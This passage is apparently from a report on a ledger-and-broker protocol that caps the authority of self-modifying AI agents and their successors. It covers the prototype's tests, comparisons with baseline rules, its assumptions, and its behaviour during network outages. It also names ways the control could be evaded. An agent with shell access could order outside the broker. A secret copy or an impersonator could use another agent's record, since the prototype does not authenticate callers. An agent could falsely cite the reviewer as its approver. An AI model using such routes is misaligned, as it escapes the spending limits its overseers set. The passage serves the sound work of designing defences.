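Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases after fixing the correct decisions in advance, 14 to allow and 18 to deny, and it decided all 32 correctly. In 24 cases, one component of an agent changes, such as its code or its choice of model. The change is a harmless rewrite, or it narrows permissions, widens permissions or weakens the controls. The other eight cases are a legitimate replacement, a legitimate re-root and six attacks.

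| Test | Result | Limit of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 32 cases through two interfaces, direct calls and messages | 64 of 64 replays correct | The same ledger is behind both interfaces |
| Logs with a deliberate violation | An independent checker rejected all 28, and accepted the 64 originals | Zhu and Wang chose the violations |
| Crashes at 16 points in a replacement | 12 recovered the state before it and 4 the state after it | One way of saving files, with no distributed database |
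| Two successors competing for one place | One winner in all 32 orderings | The commands ran one after another |

For the second test, Zhu and Wang changed a fact in a log and recalculated the surrounding checksums so that the log looked intact. The checker therefore had to detect the violation itself rather than a checksum mismatch. The checker shares no code with the ledger, which makes the result more convincing.

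Each of the 16 crashes left exactly one agent active. But in the state before the replacement, the old agent is active while the ledger still holds its allowance in reserve. The agent presumably can't order anything until somebody completes the replacement or clears the reservation, and the prototype has no timer to release the allowance.

Two more adapters connected the ledger to existing software. One used OurArk, the project that includes Enoch, and created a real descendant with 176 inherited files. The other used the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Zhu and Wang made one prepared edit with the system's own editing tool but didn't run its open-ended evolution. In both cases the broker accepted an action from the successor and refused the same action from its predecessor. Both adapters also passed the 32 cases, though each used only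 one real descendant.

Zhu and Wang also compared the protocol with simplified versions of four other rules. Accepting every request while the session lasts gives the right decision in 14 cases, refusing every changed agent in 18, and cascading revocations down the delegation chain in 23. Checking each agent against a fixed ceiling gets 29 right, close to the ledger's 32. The fixed-ceiling rule does well partly because three-quarters of the cases concern a change to a single agent, so the scores don't indicate how often a real company would need the ledger.

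These results show that the program follows its model, but they don't measure how well it would resist an attacker in use. The case descriptions already state whether a change is harmless, which is the hardest thing to find out in practice. When the purchasing agent rewrites its script for converting quotes, for example, nobody labels the change harmless. The six attack cases also omit combined permissions, one of the six failures the protocol should prevent.

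### What the ledger takes for granted

The proof rests on ten assumptions, and a company would have to make each of them true by other means. The most demanding is that every protected action passes through the broker. If the plywood buyer also has a password for a supplier's website, it can order there and the ledger will still list 25 units. Such routes are hard to close when an agent can run shell commands, as many coding agents and their sub-agents can.

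The broker also relies on a declared cost for each action. If a delivery adds an undeclared €300, the ledger's total is wrong. The companion paper therefore requires the ledger to set aside the highest possible charge before an order goes out, and the receiving service to enforce that maximum.

Lineage must also be complete, with a registered parent for every agent. A copy started in secret has no record of its own, so the broker gives it nothing. But it could use the original's record, because the prototype doesn't authenticate callers or ask for proof of a private key. A thief who knew the plywood buyer's identifier could presumably place orders in the buyer's name. The two would share the same 25 units, so total spending would stay within the limit, but the thief could spend money meant for the buyer.

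The missing check also weakens the rule against self-approval, because an agent that can send commands to the ledger could name the independent reviewer as the source of its approval. Zhu and Wang say a real deployment must add authentication. The short-lived credentials of the workload view would work well here, because they establish who is calling, and the ledger can then determine how much authority that caller has left.

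Finally, nobody may rewrite the ledger or return it to an earlier state. Restoring it from a backup would make spent units usable again, much as restoring an old list of used tokens does for spent approvals, but it would affect every agent in the population at once.

Suppliers outside the company can't consult its ledger. *Succession Receipts* (2026), an internet draft with no standing as a standard, proposes that the system governing the handover issue a receipt as evidence that authority and obligations passed legitimately to the successor. The receipt would help a supplier decide whether the veneer buyer is bound by the old agent's promises. But like a verdict from the Cognitive Continuity Test, it covers only a past change, so the supplier would still have to check the agent's current status.

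### When nobody can reach the ledger

If the broker can't consult the ledger, it refuses the request, and a timeout never counts as approval. While the second workshop has no internet connection, its agent can't order even €20 worth of screws.

The companion paper proves that no protocol can safely let each workshop continue from the last shared balance it saw after the connection between them fails. Suppose both workshops know that one unit is left when they lose contact. If only one receives a request, it has to approve it, because the unit is available. If both receive a request, neither can tell that the other has one too, so both approve, and two orders go out on one unit. Deciding at random doesn't help, because both may still approve.

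Lost or delayed replies cause a similar problem. Suppose each workshop has one unit. The first sends an order, and the reply gets lost. Head office waits an hour, assumes the order failed, and gives the unit to the second workshop, which then spends two. But the first order had gone through, so the company has placed three orders on two units. A longer wait wouldn't solve this, because head office can't tell a failed order from a slow reply.

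In the companion paper's design, the unit therefore stays charged until there is either a receipt for the order or proof that the supplier's system never accepted the order and has blocked it from being accepted later. If neither arrives, an administrator can write the unit off, and nobody can spend it again. The company may lose the use of some of its budget this way, but it can't overspend.

The company can divide the budget beforehand, giving each workshop units that only it can spend, so that both can keep buying during an outage. One may still run out while the other has plenty. Revocation also becomes slower, because a cut-off workshop can't learn that the company has revoked its agent. The furniture maker might give the second workshop ten units (€1,000) in advance, enough for a few days of screws and glue. A compromised agent there could then spend no more than that before the connection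 returns.
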